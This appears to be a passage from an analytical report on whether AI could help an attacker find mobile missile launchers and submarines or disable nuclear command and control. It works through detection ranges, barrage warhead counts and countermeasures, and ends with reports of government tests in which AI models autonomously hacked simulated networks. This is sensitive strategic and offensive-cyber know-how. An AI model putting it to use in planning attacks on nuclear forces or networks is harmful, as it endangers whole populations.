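Buildings, hills and trees can block the radar. If a launcher drives three metres from a row of three-storey buildings, a satellite on the other side of the buildings must be at least 51 degrees above the horizon to detect it. The radar also can't detect moving vehicles when the satellite is almost overhead, more than 70 degrees above the horizon. Li estimated that the chance of detecting the launcher would be less than one in four. On a road lined with wide-crowned trees, it would be almost zero.

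Moving-target radar also loses sight of a launcher on almost every turn, because it can't detect a vehicle travelling at right angles to its line of sight. At 20 km/h, a launcher driving in a straight line could disappear for 36 to 100 seconds and travel 200 to 560 metres in that time. On an empty road the radar can pick the launcher up again, but at a busy junction it may not be clear which vehicle to follow. AI could help by comparing the vehicles' sizes, speeds and likely routes before and after the gap. A second satellite watching from another direction would help more.

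Li also proposed covering the launcher with a flat-sided box that would reflect radar away from the satellite. If the box reduced the launcher's radar cross-section, or how large it appears to radar, from 10 square metres to 0.2, the United States would need 200 satellites instead of 21 to keep the same coverage. At the theoretical limit of 0.01 square metres, it would need 2,139. Offsetting the boxes would cost the United States far more than the boxes would cost China. Satellites are now cheaper, so deploying 200 would be much easier than in 2007, but Li's calculation assumed large, powerful radars, and small satellites carry much weaker ones.

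### How uncertainty grows

When the attacker loses sight of a launcher, the area where it could be starts to grow. In time t, a launcher moving at speed v can get up to vt away from where it was last seen. It is therefore somewhere in a circle with area

A = π(vt)² = πv²t²

At 40 km/h, a launcher can travel 13.3 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 560 square kilometres. Doubling either the speed or the time quadruples that area.

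This is an upper limit, because it assumes the launcher can drive straight in any direction. If it has to stay on a single road, it must be somewhere along a stretch of about 27 kilometres. If there are several roads, the attacker has to cover all of them inside the circle.

An attacker that can't narrow down the launcher's location any further can use a barrage, exploding enough warheads to destroy the launcher wherever it is. Li used a lethal radius of 2.875 kilometres for a 100-kiloton warhead against a launcher. One warhead can then cover 5.75 kilometres of road or, allowing for overlap between explosions, about 16.5 square kilometres of open ground. China averaged 0.17 kilometres of road per square kilometre. For a launcher moving at 40 km/h, these figures give the following results.

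| Time since last sighting | Possible area | Warheads needed if there is one road | Warheads needed for an average Chinese road network | Warheads needed to cover the whole circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 270 km² | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 20 minutes | 560 km² | 5 | 17 | 34 |
| 38 minutes | 2,000 km² | 9 | 60 | 120 |

Li estimates that a submarine missile fired from 4,000 kilometres away would take 14 minutes to arrive. The top row counts only this flight time, so it assumes that the attacker knows exactly where the launcher is when the attacker fires. The bottom row adds a 24-minute gap between satellite passes. China has built many more roads since the survey Li used, so the number needed to cover its road network would now be higher.

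Driving faster helps a launcher escape a barrage. Li calculated that it would take 40 to 80 warheads to destroy one launcher after 14 minutes at 90 km/h, though such a heavy vehicle would struggle to go that fast. But driving faster also makes the launcher easier for moving-target radar to detect. Crews might therefore drive slowly while trying to hide and quickly once they believe an attack is under way.

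Li concluded that movement alone could not protect the 20 launchers that the study assumed China would have. Even if each launcher took 80 warheads to destroy, the United States could have destroyed all 20 with the 1,632 smaller warheads it then had on its submarines, provided it knew where the launchers were. Destroying 100 launchers, however, would take 800 to 1,600 of the roughly 1,770 warheads the United States now has deployed for all purposes, at 8 to 16 per launcher.

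### Getting a weapon there in time

AI could shorten the delay between a sighting and an order to fire, but it can't remove the missile's flight time. Suppose that analysis and approval take five minutes and the missile takes 20 to arrive. If AI cut the five minutes to zero, the area in which a launcher moving at 40 km/h could be when the missile arrived would shrink from about 870 to 560 square kilometres, which is still far too large for one warhead. Intercontinental and submarine missiles usually take 20 to 40 minutes, and Fetter and Sankaran note that cruise missiles would take hours to reach nuclear forces inside Russia or China.

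The attacker could in theory send a missile new directions during its flight. But US nuclear missiles don't accept outside signals after launch, and today's ballistic missile warheads can't steer once they are falling.

Neither limit is permanent. The United States developed manoeuvring warheads in the 1970s, and a future weapon could carry its own sensor and image-recognition software so it wouldn't need a radio signal. The software would have to identify launchers despite netting, disguises and decoys in the last moments of flight. Until a state has many such weapons, it would probably need a barrage to hit moving launchers at long range, however good its satellites are.

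### The North Korean case

North Korea is small, and its enemies can fly surveillance aircraft close to its borders. Lieber and Press modelled a search for its launchers by mapping the country's roads and calculating which parts the mountains would hide from radar satellites and drones. They assumed that the launchers stay in hardened shelters in peacetime and that some would disperse in a conflict.

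A radar satellite passing within 1,500 kilometres of the Korean peninsula could observe an average of 90 per cent of the roads. If the United States and its allies shared data from their military and intelligence satellites, the gap between passes could be as short as 24 minutes. Four drones flying 80 kilometres outside North Korean territory could continuously watch 54 per cent of the roads. Four stealthy drones inside the country could identify vehicles on 84 per cent of the roads within five minutes' flight. Together, the two groups of drones could cover 97 per cent.

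These percentages measure how much of the road network the sensors can observe, and the chance of finding every launcher would be lower. The stealthy drones have to survive North Korea's air defences and need another sensor to direct their search. A launcher can also leave the roads by entering a tunnel. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, North Korea's missile bases almost always have underground facilities for their launchers, often in narrow dead-end valleys. *Developing the Direction of Military Space Capabilities in South Korea* cites mountains and the curvature of the earth as reasons South Korea still has trouble watching the whole of the North.

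Crews could use the gaps between satellites to move from one shelter to another. A launcher travelling at 40 km/h covers 16 kilometres in 24 minutes. The crews would need to know when satellites were coming, and LaFoy, in *SinpoSatBot Post Mortem*, describes a small program built to show that someone could work this out without sophisticated radar. Lieber and Press accept that crews could move this way, but they think the short gaps would leave little room for error. Their count leaves out optical satellites and civilian radar satellites, which could make the gaps even shorter.

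Even a small force is hard to eliminate entirely. CSIS (2025) estimates that the North Korean base at Sinpung-dong, one of roughly 15 to 20 undeclared missile bases and support sites, holds six to nine intercontinental missiles with their launchers. The Korea Daily's *New North Korea ICBM base discovered, nuclear threat to U.S. mainland* reports that in a conflict the launchers would leave the base, meet specialised warhead units and operate from scattered sites their crews had already surveyed. If an attacker had a 97 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of nine launchers, and the outcomes were independent, it would have only a 76 per cent chance of destroying them all.

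### Whether hiding stays cheaper than searching

Later work on radar satellites has been more optimistic about launchers' survival. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald designed several satellite constellations and ran repeated random simulations to estimate how often they would detect launchers. MacDonald then modelled the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position and simulated attacks that covered the possible area with warheads, against an equal and a weaker opponent. A system that could track launchers would need 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and would cost a few hundred billion dollars. Several countermeasures that were cheap or already available could defeat it.

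Mass-produced satellites could greatly reduce that price, so the countermeasures matter more than the cost. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argued that other researchers had implicitly assumed that crews would operate their launchers badly, and had therefore greatly underestimated how hard the launchers are to track. MacDonald considered several kinds of sensor working together and found that simple changes in how crews operate would be enough to protect launchers today, and that technical countermeasures, some already in use, could protect them into the near future.

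Lieber and Press also expect countermeasures. Lieber told Inside Science that North Korea would develop countermeasures against whatever technology the United States built. But he and Press think the searching side will usually have the advantage, because it tends to be richer and the hiding side has to defeat many kinds of sensor at once. They add that many countermeasures create new weaknesses. Crews that stop using their radios are harder to find but easier to cut off from their commanders. If they avoid coastal roads, the attacker has a smaller area to search. New air defences around a hidden base may reveal that something valuable is there.

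*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) describes mobile missiles and the search for them as two systems that evolve in response to each other. If so, neither side is likely to keep a lasting advantage. But an attacker planning a disarming strike has to defeat the countermeasures protecting nearly every launcher at the same moment, while the defender needs only a few launchers to escape. Lieber and Press make a good case that launchers are becoming easier to find, but this falls far short of showing that an attacker could find them all.

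### China and Russia

China and Russia are much harder to search than North Korea. In Lieber and Press's model, a radar satellite could scan up to 270,000 square kilometres in one pass, more than twice the area of North Korea. Scanning all of China would take about 37 passes. An attacker would concentrate on the areas around known bases. But drones outside the border couldn't see far into either country, and drones inside would face much stronger air defences than North Korea's.

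Both countries are also improving their anti-satellite weapons. Destroying a few large radar satellites could open long gaps in coverage. Fetter and Sankaran think large constellations of small satellites would be much harder to disable, because the owner could keep launching replacements. Jamming the radars might be easier than shooting them down. Jamming or destroying them could also convince the satellites' owner that war was imminent and that it should strike before its coverage got worse.

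China has nevertheless lived with considerable doubt about its ability to retaliate. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test China's forces against a Soviet first strike in 1984 and American first strikes in 2000 and 2010. In all three cases, Chinese retaliation was far from assured. Wu concluded that China needs very little confidence in its retaliation to consider its deterrent effective. The most recent case predates China's large nuclear expansion, so the model doesn't show how many weapons would survive today.

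CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that recent Israeli and Ukrainian attacks on strategic forces show it is getting harder for these forces to survive, and that China still has this problem despite building hundreds of silos. These attacks are limited evidence about mobile launchers, though. The Russian bombers that Ukraine damaged were parked at airbases, where they were much easier to find than a truck on the road.

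Mobile launchers are exposed before they leave their bases. Lieber and Press write that China appears to keep its launchers in garrisons in peacetime and plans to send them to remote protected sites in a crisis. An attacker could strike when it saw the launchers preparing to leave, or target the remote sites if it already knew where they were. Recognising unusual activity at a known base is much easier for AI than following a disguised truck across a country. Li suggested that China occasionally move a few launchers to new hiding places in peacetime, choosing cloudy weather and sheltered routes and storing the warheads separately.

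Warning of an attack would also help launchers still at their bases, if their crews were ready to drive. In ten minutes of driving at 40 km/h, a launcher could get almost seven kilometres away, well outside the lethal radius of a 100-kiloton warhead aimed at the base. An attacker would need about eight warheads to cover everywhere it could have gone. Russia has had a warning system for decades and China is building one, so an attacker would have to find the launchers and also keep their crews from learning in time that missiles were on the way.

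## Finding missile submarines

A satellite can photograph a missile launcher on an open road but not a submarine in deep water, because seawater absorbs radar waves almost immediately and light within a few hundred metres. Sound travels much further, so navies have mostly hunted submarines by listening for them, and designers have spent decades making submarines quieter.

The search area is also enormous. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) says that American missile submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, more than twice the area of China. Russia and China keep theirs in bastions, seas near their own coasts that their ships and aircraft can defend. Stefanick puts the bastions at very roughly three million square kilometres for each country.

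### Sonar

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It makes no sound, so the submarine's crew can't tell that anyone is listening. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

The range at which a microphone array can detect a submarine depends on the submarine's speed, the array's size and local water conditions. Stefanick cites a Chinese study that estimated how well American arrays could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide passage from the East China Sea into the Pacific.

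| Type of array | Range against a slow submarine | Range against a fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

At the longest range against a slow submarine, two seabed arrays could cover the strait. At the shortest, it would take 25.

AI can extend these ranges by learning to pick out faint patterns in noisy recordings. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so software that could recognise a signal ten times weaker would detect a submarine about three times further away. A towed array that now detects a slow submarine at 3 kilometres would detect it at about 9.5 kilometres. That would be a big improvement for a navy protecting a convoy, but the range would still be tiny compared with the size of an ocean.

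Changes in the sea can matter more than that. Stefanick notes that background noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, which by the same rule changes the detection range tenfold. In the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, growing ship traffic has recently raised the noise about tenfold per decade. Better software can't recover a signal that noise has completely masked.

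Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies most often expected to expose submarines and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection. Sanchez expected the improvement to be incremental and thought a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. This judgement rests on what AI has achieved in unclassified work, according to Sanchez's summary of the research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*. Navies keep their best sonar secret, so the state of the art may be better. Pimpale is far more optimistic about finding submarines, but also doubts that better sonar software alone would end the submarines' advantage.

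Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can detect a submarine that makes no noise. Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency systems at about 50 to 100 kilometres. Higher-frequency systems have a much shorter range, and one type typically reaches 3.5 to 5 kilometres in the shallow Yellow Sea. A submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, which gives the crew time to avoid the searcher. AI could help to tell a submarine's echo from that of a rock, but it can't stop the submarine from hearing a loud pulse.

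A navy can put a sonar transmitter in one place and silent receivers in others, so that an intruder doesn't know where the receivers are. This works best close to home, where the navy can lay cables and protect the equipment. Russia and China could use it to detect the American submarines that come looking for theirs.

### Magnetism, wakes, light and neutrinos

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the earth's magnetic field. Stefanick puts the detection range at about one kilometre. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor would have to be eight times as sensitive to double its range.

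Quantum sensors, which use quantum effects to measure very weak fields, could increase the detection range. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (2025) suggests that they could take away the stealth that submarines have relied on for decades. *Quantum Technology for Military Applications* (2021) mentions a possible range of 6 kilometres for one type, but notes that sonar reaches further and that these sensors may have little effect on missile submarines. Extending the range from one kilometre to six would require sensors 216 times as sensitive. Even then, watching 10 million square kilometres of ocean at once would take almost 90,000 of them. More sensitive instruments also pick up more distortions from other sources, and decoys could imitate a submarine's magnetic field. AI could filter out some of the clutter and combine readings from many sensors, but it would not change how quickly the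 field fades with distance.

A moving submarine also disturbs the water behind it, and the disturbance can reach the surface, where synthetic aperture radar, which satellites also use to look for launchers, can sometimes detect it. The signal is strongest when the submarine is fast and shallow and the sea is calm. A missile submarine on patrol can stay deep and move at a few kilometres an hour, and Stefanick found no evidence that satellites can reliably detect a submarine moving this way. Pimpale considers wakes promising because much of the remaining work is signal processing, which AI can speed up. A state could also train its software on wakes from its own submarines, whose positions it knows. But the software would have to work on another country's submarines in different seas and weather, and it couldn't detect a wake that doesn't reach the surface.

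Lidar works much like radar but uses laser light instead of radio waves. Certain colours penetrate seawater well enough that, according to Pimpale, lidar can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface, and China is developing a system to reach 500 metres. Cloud blocks the laser, and over the Taiwan Strait, for example, it covers between 50 and nearly 80 per cent of the sky. Pimpale replies that an attacker can choose a clear day, but the sky would have to be clear over every submarine's patrol area on the same day.

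Lidar from orbit also needs a lot of power. A satellite moves at about 7 kilometres per second, so its laser has to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a 10-metre-wide submarine three times. At one joule per pulse, Stefanick calculates, the laser would need about 2 kilowatts to scan a single line along the ocean. Scanning a strip 10 kilometres wide, with lines 100 metres apart, would take 100 times as much power and could still miss a submarine lying between two lines. AI might help to design cheaper satellites and recognise fainter returns, but cloud and murky water would still limit what the satellites could detect.

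The most exotic method would detect the antineutrinos emitted by a submarine's reactor. These particles pass through water and steel almost unhindered, so a submarine can't block them, but detectors also miss almost all of them. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (Hallsjö, 2026) models a 20,000-tonne detector in the Strait of Gibraltar and a submarine with a 100-megawatt reactor passing about 3 kilometres away at 18 knots. The detector would register an average of only 1.6 antineutrinos from the reactor. If operators raised an alarm at two or more detections, they would catch the submarine about half the time.

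Covering the much wider gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to the same standard would take about 133 of these detectors, weighing 2.7 million tonnes in total. A submarine could also weaken its signal by slowing down. In Hallsjö's main model, halving the speed cuts the signal to a quarter. Pimpale hopes that newer physics could make the detectors far smaller, but one of the effects involved may not be physically possible. AI might help determine whether it is, but it can't make a detector register particles that pass straight through.

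### Why false alarms matter

Suppose 10 submarines are hiding in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, which the attacker divides into 100,000 patches of 100 square kilometres each. The attacker's sensors wrongly report a submarine in 0.1 per cent of the empty patches. One scan produces about 100 false contacts, so even if the sensors detect every submarine, only about one contact in 11 is real. Scanning every hour would produce about 2,400 false contacts a day.

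The attacker could make the software stricter, but then it would miss more submarines. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent and the chance of detecting each submarine to 80 per cent. The scan would then produce about 10 false contacts and 8 true ones, and miss two submarines. That would be excellent in a conventional war, but useless for a disarming strike because the two missed submarines could still retaliate.

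Checking each patch twice would help a lot if errors were independent, because almost no empty patch would produce two false alarms. But a wreck or an underwater ridge can cause the same false alarm every time. A submarine moving at 10 km/h may also leave its patch within an hour.

Tracking software is meant to solve this by linking contacts that fit the path of a moving submarine. With enough false contacts, it links those too and produces tracks of submarines that don't exist. Stefanick points out that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power. AI could reduce false alarms by extracting more information from each recording and by comparing different kinds of sensor, which rarely produce the same false alarm. This is probably AI's most useful contribution to the search, but it still depends on each sensor having picked up some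 trace of the submarine.

The defender can add false contacts on purpose. A loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine can sound convincing from a distance in shallow water, because the water removes some of the detail that would reveal the recording as fake. Russia has advertised an underwater drone called Surrogat that imitates a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 kilometres. Decoys like this could force a hunter to spend hours investigating contacts while the defender's sensors searched for the hunter.

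### The dispute over drones

Underwater drones could carry sensors closer to submarines. In a chapter of the 2019 SIPRI volume, Boulanin describes a disagreement about them. David Hambling argued in a 2016 briefing that drones in large enough numbers would make nuclear deterrence at sea obsolete. Jonathan Gates replied the same year that few of the sensors drones carry could detect a deeply submerged submarine, and that those sensors have short ranges. He added that submarines patrol such large areas that even many drones would have a negligible chance of finding them. But he thought drones could form a useful barrier at narrow passages and near an enemy's ports.

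Baker (2024) renewed the warning in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, arguing that American policymakers should prepare for a time when sensors are everywhere and the submarine fleet is vulnerable. Drones have become cheaper and more capable since 2016, but their need for energy and communication limits them.

Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large American drone fitted with an improved power source. It could travel 560 kilometres at 19 km/h, or about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 km/h. Even at the lower speed, it would run out of energy in 12 or 13 days, while a nuclear submarine can stay out for months. Diesel engines would let a drone run longer, but they are noisy. Pimpale suggests small reactors, but Stefanick thinks a nuclear-powered drone quiet enough for the job would cost almost as much as a crewed submarine.

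Drones could instead follow a submarine in relays. Nobody would know the route in advance, so replacements would have to be waiting wherever the submarine might go. Stefanick calculates that if drones could communicate over up to 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them, plus many more in transit or under repair. If they could communicate over 50 kilometres, the number would fall to 4,000, but the submarine would be more likely to hear them.

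AI removes one obstacle to Hambling's idea by letting a drone on a long patrol avoid fishing nets, cope with currents and decide what to investigate without asking for help. It helps much less with the problems of energy and communication. Gates's objections therefore still hold in the open ocean, but they are weaker in straits and near ports, as he recognised.

### Finding a submarine and staying with it

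Stefanick analysed an American search of a bastion, using assumptions that favour the searcher. Five missile submarines each patrol a separate area of 600,000 square kilometres, and the United States knows where these areas are. Two attack submarines, which are built to hunt ships and other submarines, search each area at 10 km/h. They detect everything within 10 kilometres, never raise a false alarm and meet no opposition.

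Each attack submarine searches a strip 20 kilometres wide, so the pair covers 400 square kilometres an hour and the whole area in about 63 days. This would be enough if the missile submarine stayed still. If it moves, it can wander into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of having found it after time t is then roughly

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where T is the 63 days needed to cover the area once. After 63 days the chance is only 63 per cent. It takes about 180 days to reach 95 per cent for each submarine, and even then the chance of having found all five is about 77 per cent. Doubling the detection range would halve these times, so better sonar software would make a real difference. But the search would still take months, and the hunters would have to keep track of the first submarines while they looked for the rest.

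Following a submarine is hard because passive sonar gives only the target's direction. To estimate the distance, the follower has to manoeuvre and listen from several positions, which is difficult unless it is quieter and faster than its target. The missile submarine can also lead a follower past its own side's sensors. The Soviet and American navies checked behind their own submarines for followers, a practice they called "delousing".

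While an attack submarine searches for a missile submarine, the defender's sensors search for the attack submarine. If the defender is three times as likely to succeed in a given hour, it has a 75 per cent chance of succeeding first. The defender can raise this chance by adding sensors, and China and Russia can also use mines and patrol aircraft in their own bastions.

An attacker could avoid the search by waiting outside the port and following each submarine as it left. This is more realistic than searching, and it matters most for Britain, which normally has only one submarine at sea. But the defender can concentrate its protection around its ports.

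### Destroying every submarine at once

A missile submarine is vulnerable once an attacker knows exactly where it is. Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton underwater explosion could destroy a modern submarine 3.6 kilometres away. A submarine moving at 9 km/h would travel only about 3 kilometres during a missile's 20-minute flight. If its crew received a warning and sped up to 37 km/h, it could travel more than 12 kilometres, and the attacker would need at least a dozen such explosions to cover the area it could have reached.

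An aircraft or ship carrying torpedoes would usually take longer to arrive. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that this delay would give the target submarine's crew time for countermeasures, and that changing water conditions might make the sensors lose contact. Keeping an armed attack submarine behind each target would remove the delay, but the attacker would have to trail every one successfully.

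An attacker also has to hit all the submarines at the same time. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* reports that eight to ten American missile submarines are on patrol at any time. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of ten, and the outcomes were independent, it would have a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all, compared with 95 per cent against one British submarine.

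A single surviving American submarine could do enormous damage. Each submarine has up to 20 missiles, which usually carry four or five warheads each and can carry eight, so the present maximum is 160 warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives an average of 90. Some accounts exaggerate the number. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, the researcher Sam Winter-Levy said that each submarine could carry as many as 200.

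The figure of 200 may come from the submarines' original design. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, they each carried 24 missiles until New START reduced the number to 20, and 24 missiles with eight warheads each would make 192. The *Defense Primer* also counts about 1,000 warheads on 12 operational submarines, or about 83 each, which supports the lower estimate. Now that New START has expired, the United States could load more. The difference between 90 and 200 hardly matters to an attacker.

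### When the United States could track Soviet submarines

Missile submarines have not always been safe. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that American intelligence had been much better at finding Soviet retaliatory forces, including submarines, than most scholars believed.

In the 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to approach the United States. Many went through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the United States had placed a network of seabed microphones. In deep water, layers of different temperature and pressure can trap sound and carry it for hundreds of kilometres. The network gave a submarine's rough position, and aircraft and attack submarines then located it more precisely.

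Longer-range missiles let the Soviet Union move its submarines into bastions in the 1980s. The United States responded by deploying towed arrays, tapping Soviet undersea cables and sending attack submarines into the bastions. Stefanick reports that David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". This is one officer's recollection, but few people were better placed to know.

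This history is good evidence that a country's missile submarines can become vulnerable for a time, and that the country may not know how vulnerable they are. It is weaker evidence that this will happen again soon. The United States had much quieter submarines than the Soviet Union, favourable geography and, in 1985, 96 attack submarines. By late 2022 it had 50. Russia's newest submarines are nearly as quiet as American ones. China's are probably noisier, but a retired senior US Navy intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that they were not loud enough to find with high certainty at the start of a crisis.

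Even at its most successful, the United States tracked Soviet submarines one at a time over many years. It never had to show that it could sink them all within minutes while also destroying the rest of the Soviet arsenal.

### Whether AI could open another window

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. He argues that the hunter has to succeed at every step, while the defender can add uncertainty at any of them. New sensors and drones are also easier to install and maintain near home, so they will protect a country's own bastions before they threaten an adversary's distant ones.

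Lieber and Press argued that better sensors, data analysis and drones were making submarines easier to find. In *Correspondence* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), an exchange of letters about their article, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for this claim about American missile submarines. The objection is fair, because success in finding noisy Soviet submarines in narrow waters doesn't show that anyone can find quiet American ones in the open ocean. But it leaves open whether Chinese or Russian submarines are becoming more vulnerable.

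Pimpale proposes a more specific system in which radar and lidar satellites would search the oceans, drones would follow up contacts and trail submarines, and AI would combine all the data. Pimpale accepts that no state could find all of another's submarines today and that no single method would be enough, but argues that a state with a large lead in AI-assisted research could build the whole system in two to four years, while a rival would need five to seven years to build new submarines. To delay the rival's response, the leading state might hide the radar inside an ordinary communications constellation such as Starlink.

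Stefanick and Pimpale disagree partly because Stefanick assumes that both sides will improve their sensors more or less in parallel, while Pimpale assumes that one side will pull ahead. If one side does pull ahead, Stefanick's 20 years could be too long. But comparing how long it takes to build satellites and submarines understates how quickly the defender can respond. A crew can dive deeper or slow down the same day, and a navy can deploy decoys much faster than it can replace its fleet. Submarines can also go under polar ice, where neither radar nor lidar satellites can track them. The attacker would have to keep the system secret or make it good enough to work despite these responses.

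The sensors that states are building mostly cover particular seas. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a five-layer Chinese network in the western Pacific, stretching from the seabed to space. In August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces practised hunting submarines together near Vladivostok and shared tracking data in real time. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China's undersea expansion was arguably the most consequential by any country since the cold war.

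This network could make the western Pacific much more dangerous for American attack submarines, and so help protect China's missile submarines in their bastions. American missile submarines are less exposed, because they can patrol elsewhere and hit targets from thousands of kilometres away. The Guardian raises the possibility that contested sea lanes and coastal waters will be closely watched while remote depths stay hidden. That would be worse for a country whose submarines have to pass through a watched strait than for one with open ocean outside its ports.

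Pimpale's argument doesn't require an attacker to find every submarine. An attacker that missed one or two could try to jam the radio signals that carry their launch orders. Jamming would delay retaliation unless the crews had authority to fire without orders.

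## Disabling nuclear command and control

A missile that survives a first strike can't be used to retaliate if nobody orders its launch or the order never reaches its crew. To prevent retaliation this way, an attacker would have to defeat a network of people, radios and computers rather than find every submarine and mobile launcher. AI has recently become much better at attacking computers.

### From detection to launch

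Retaliation takes four steps. Sensors detect the attack, leaders decide how to respond, communications systems carry the order, and crews check that the order is genuine and launch. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that more than 150 separate systems support these steps in the United States.

| Step | Who or what carries it out | What an attacker would have to do | What stands in the way |
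|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the attack | Infrared satellites, early-warning radars, detectors of nuclear explosions | Blind the sensors or make them show nothing unusual | Several kinds of sensor, and a sudden loss of data is itself a warning |
| Deciding | Leaders and officers in fixed, mobile and airborne command posts | Kill or isolate everyone who can order a launch | Deep bunkers, aircraft and reserve command posts |
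| Sending the order | Ground-based and space-based communications | Cut every route to every surviving force | Networks that use different frequencies and software |
| Launching | Crews of silos, launchers, submarines and bombers | Stop crews from receiving or carrying out a valid order | Many separate crews, some with instructions for acting alone |

An attacker needs to break only one of these steps rather than destroy every weapon, but each step has several parts that can do the same job, and the attacker must disable them all. Suppose a state has five independent ways of sending an order to a submarine, and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of cutting each. The chance of cutting all five is 59 per cent. With ten ways, it falls to 35 per cent.

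These odds improve for the attacker if the channels share a weakness, because exploiting one flaw in a program that all five use could cut them all. States guard against this by running different software on different networks, and some of the equipment may not be digital. AI that can search large amounts of code might still find a shared flaw that the defender has missed.

AI adds less to a physical attack on the command posts. Some bunkers are about 700 metres underground, which Lalwani says is deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy points out that these bunkers were never hard to find, so better tracking doesn't help.

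Command aircraft survive by moving, and the curvature of the earth helps to hide them. A radar on the ground can detect an aircraft only out to a distance of about

d = 4.1 × √h

where d is in kilometres and h is the aircraft's altitude in metres. At 10,000 metres the limit is 410 kilometres, so an aircraft circling over the middle of a large country is out of range of ground radars beyond its borders. Even if the attacker learned its position, an aircraft flying at 800 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 220,000 square kilometres by the time a missile arrived 20 minutes later. That is 400 times the area for a mobile launcher driving at 40 km/h. Winter-Levy thinks AI might make airborne and mobile command posts easier to track and might improve weapons against warning satellites, but considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to matter here.

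### Delaying retaliation or preventing it

An attacker can delay retaliation much more easily than prevent it. Prevention requires keeping the order from ever reaching the surviving forces, whereas delay requires only holding it up until engineers restore a link, a reserve command post takes over or crews act on instructions they already have. Winter-Levy suggests that cyberattacks could contribute to a disarming strike by causing such a delay. How much the delay helps depends on what the attacker can do with the time.

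Disabling command and control for a few minutes could be enough to stop a state from launching its silo-based missiles in time. By the estimates given earlier, a state under attack from land-based missiles has at most about ten minutes to spare if it wants to launch before they land. A slightly longer delay would keep its missiles in their silos as surely as a permanent failure would.

To destroy mobile launchers, the attacker would need to delay retaliation for hours. Suppose 20 launchers survive the first wave, a radar satellite passes over every 24 minutes, and each pass gives the attacker a 20 per cent chance of finding and destroying each remaining launcher. An average of 16 launchers would be left after one pass, and fewer than one after 15 passes, which would take six hours. The real odds would probably be worse for the attacker, because crews waiting for orders could park under cover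 and stay there. The attacker would also need enough weapons ready to strike each launcher when it was found.

A six-hour delay would barely help an attacker search for submarines. In Stefanick's model, two attack submarines take 63 days to cover one patrol area, so six more hours would raise the chance of finding a given submarine by less than half a percentage point. The delay would help only against a submarine whose position the attacker already knew fairly well. It is therefore more useful against a state that relies on land-based missiles than against Britain or France.

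### What AI can now do to computer networks

The strongest public evidence comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising or testing attacks). It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and its designers did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

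*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models began with a network connection but no login details for the company's systems. AISI told them only to gain administrative control of the research computers. They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

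This was rapid progress. AISI had reported only in April 2026 that a model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, could complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos also successfully attacked a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts. Such systems run physical machinery, so that result may be more relevant to military equipment than the attack on the company network.

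Tests on real software support the same conclusion. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI on one such evaluation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. The company said its early tests could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

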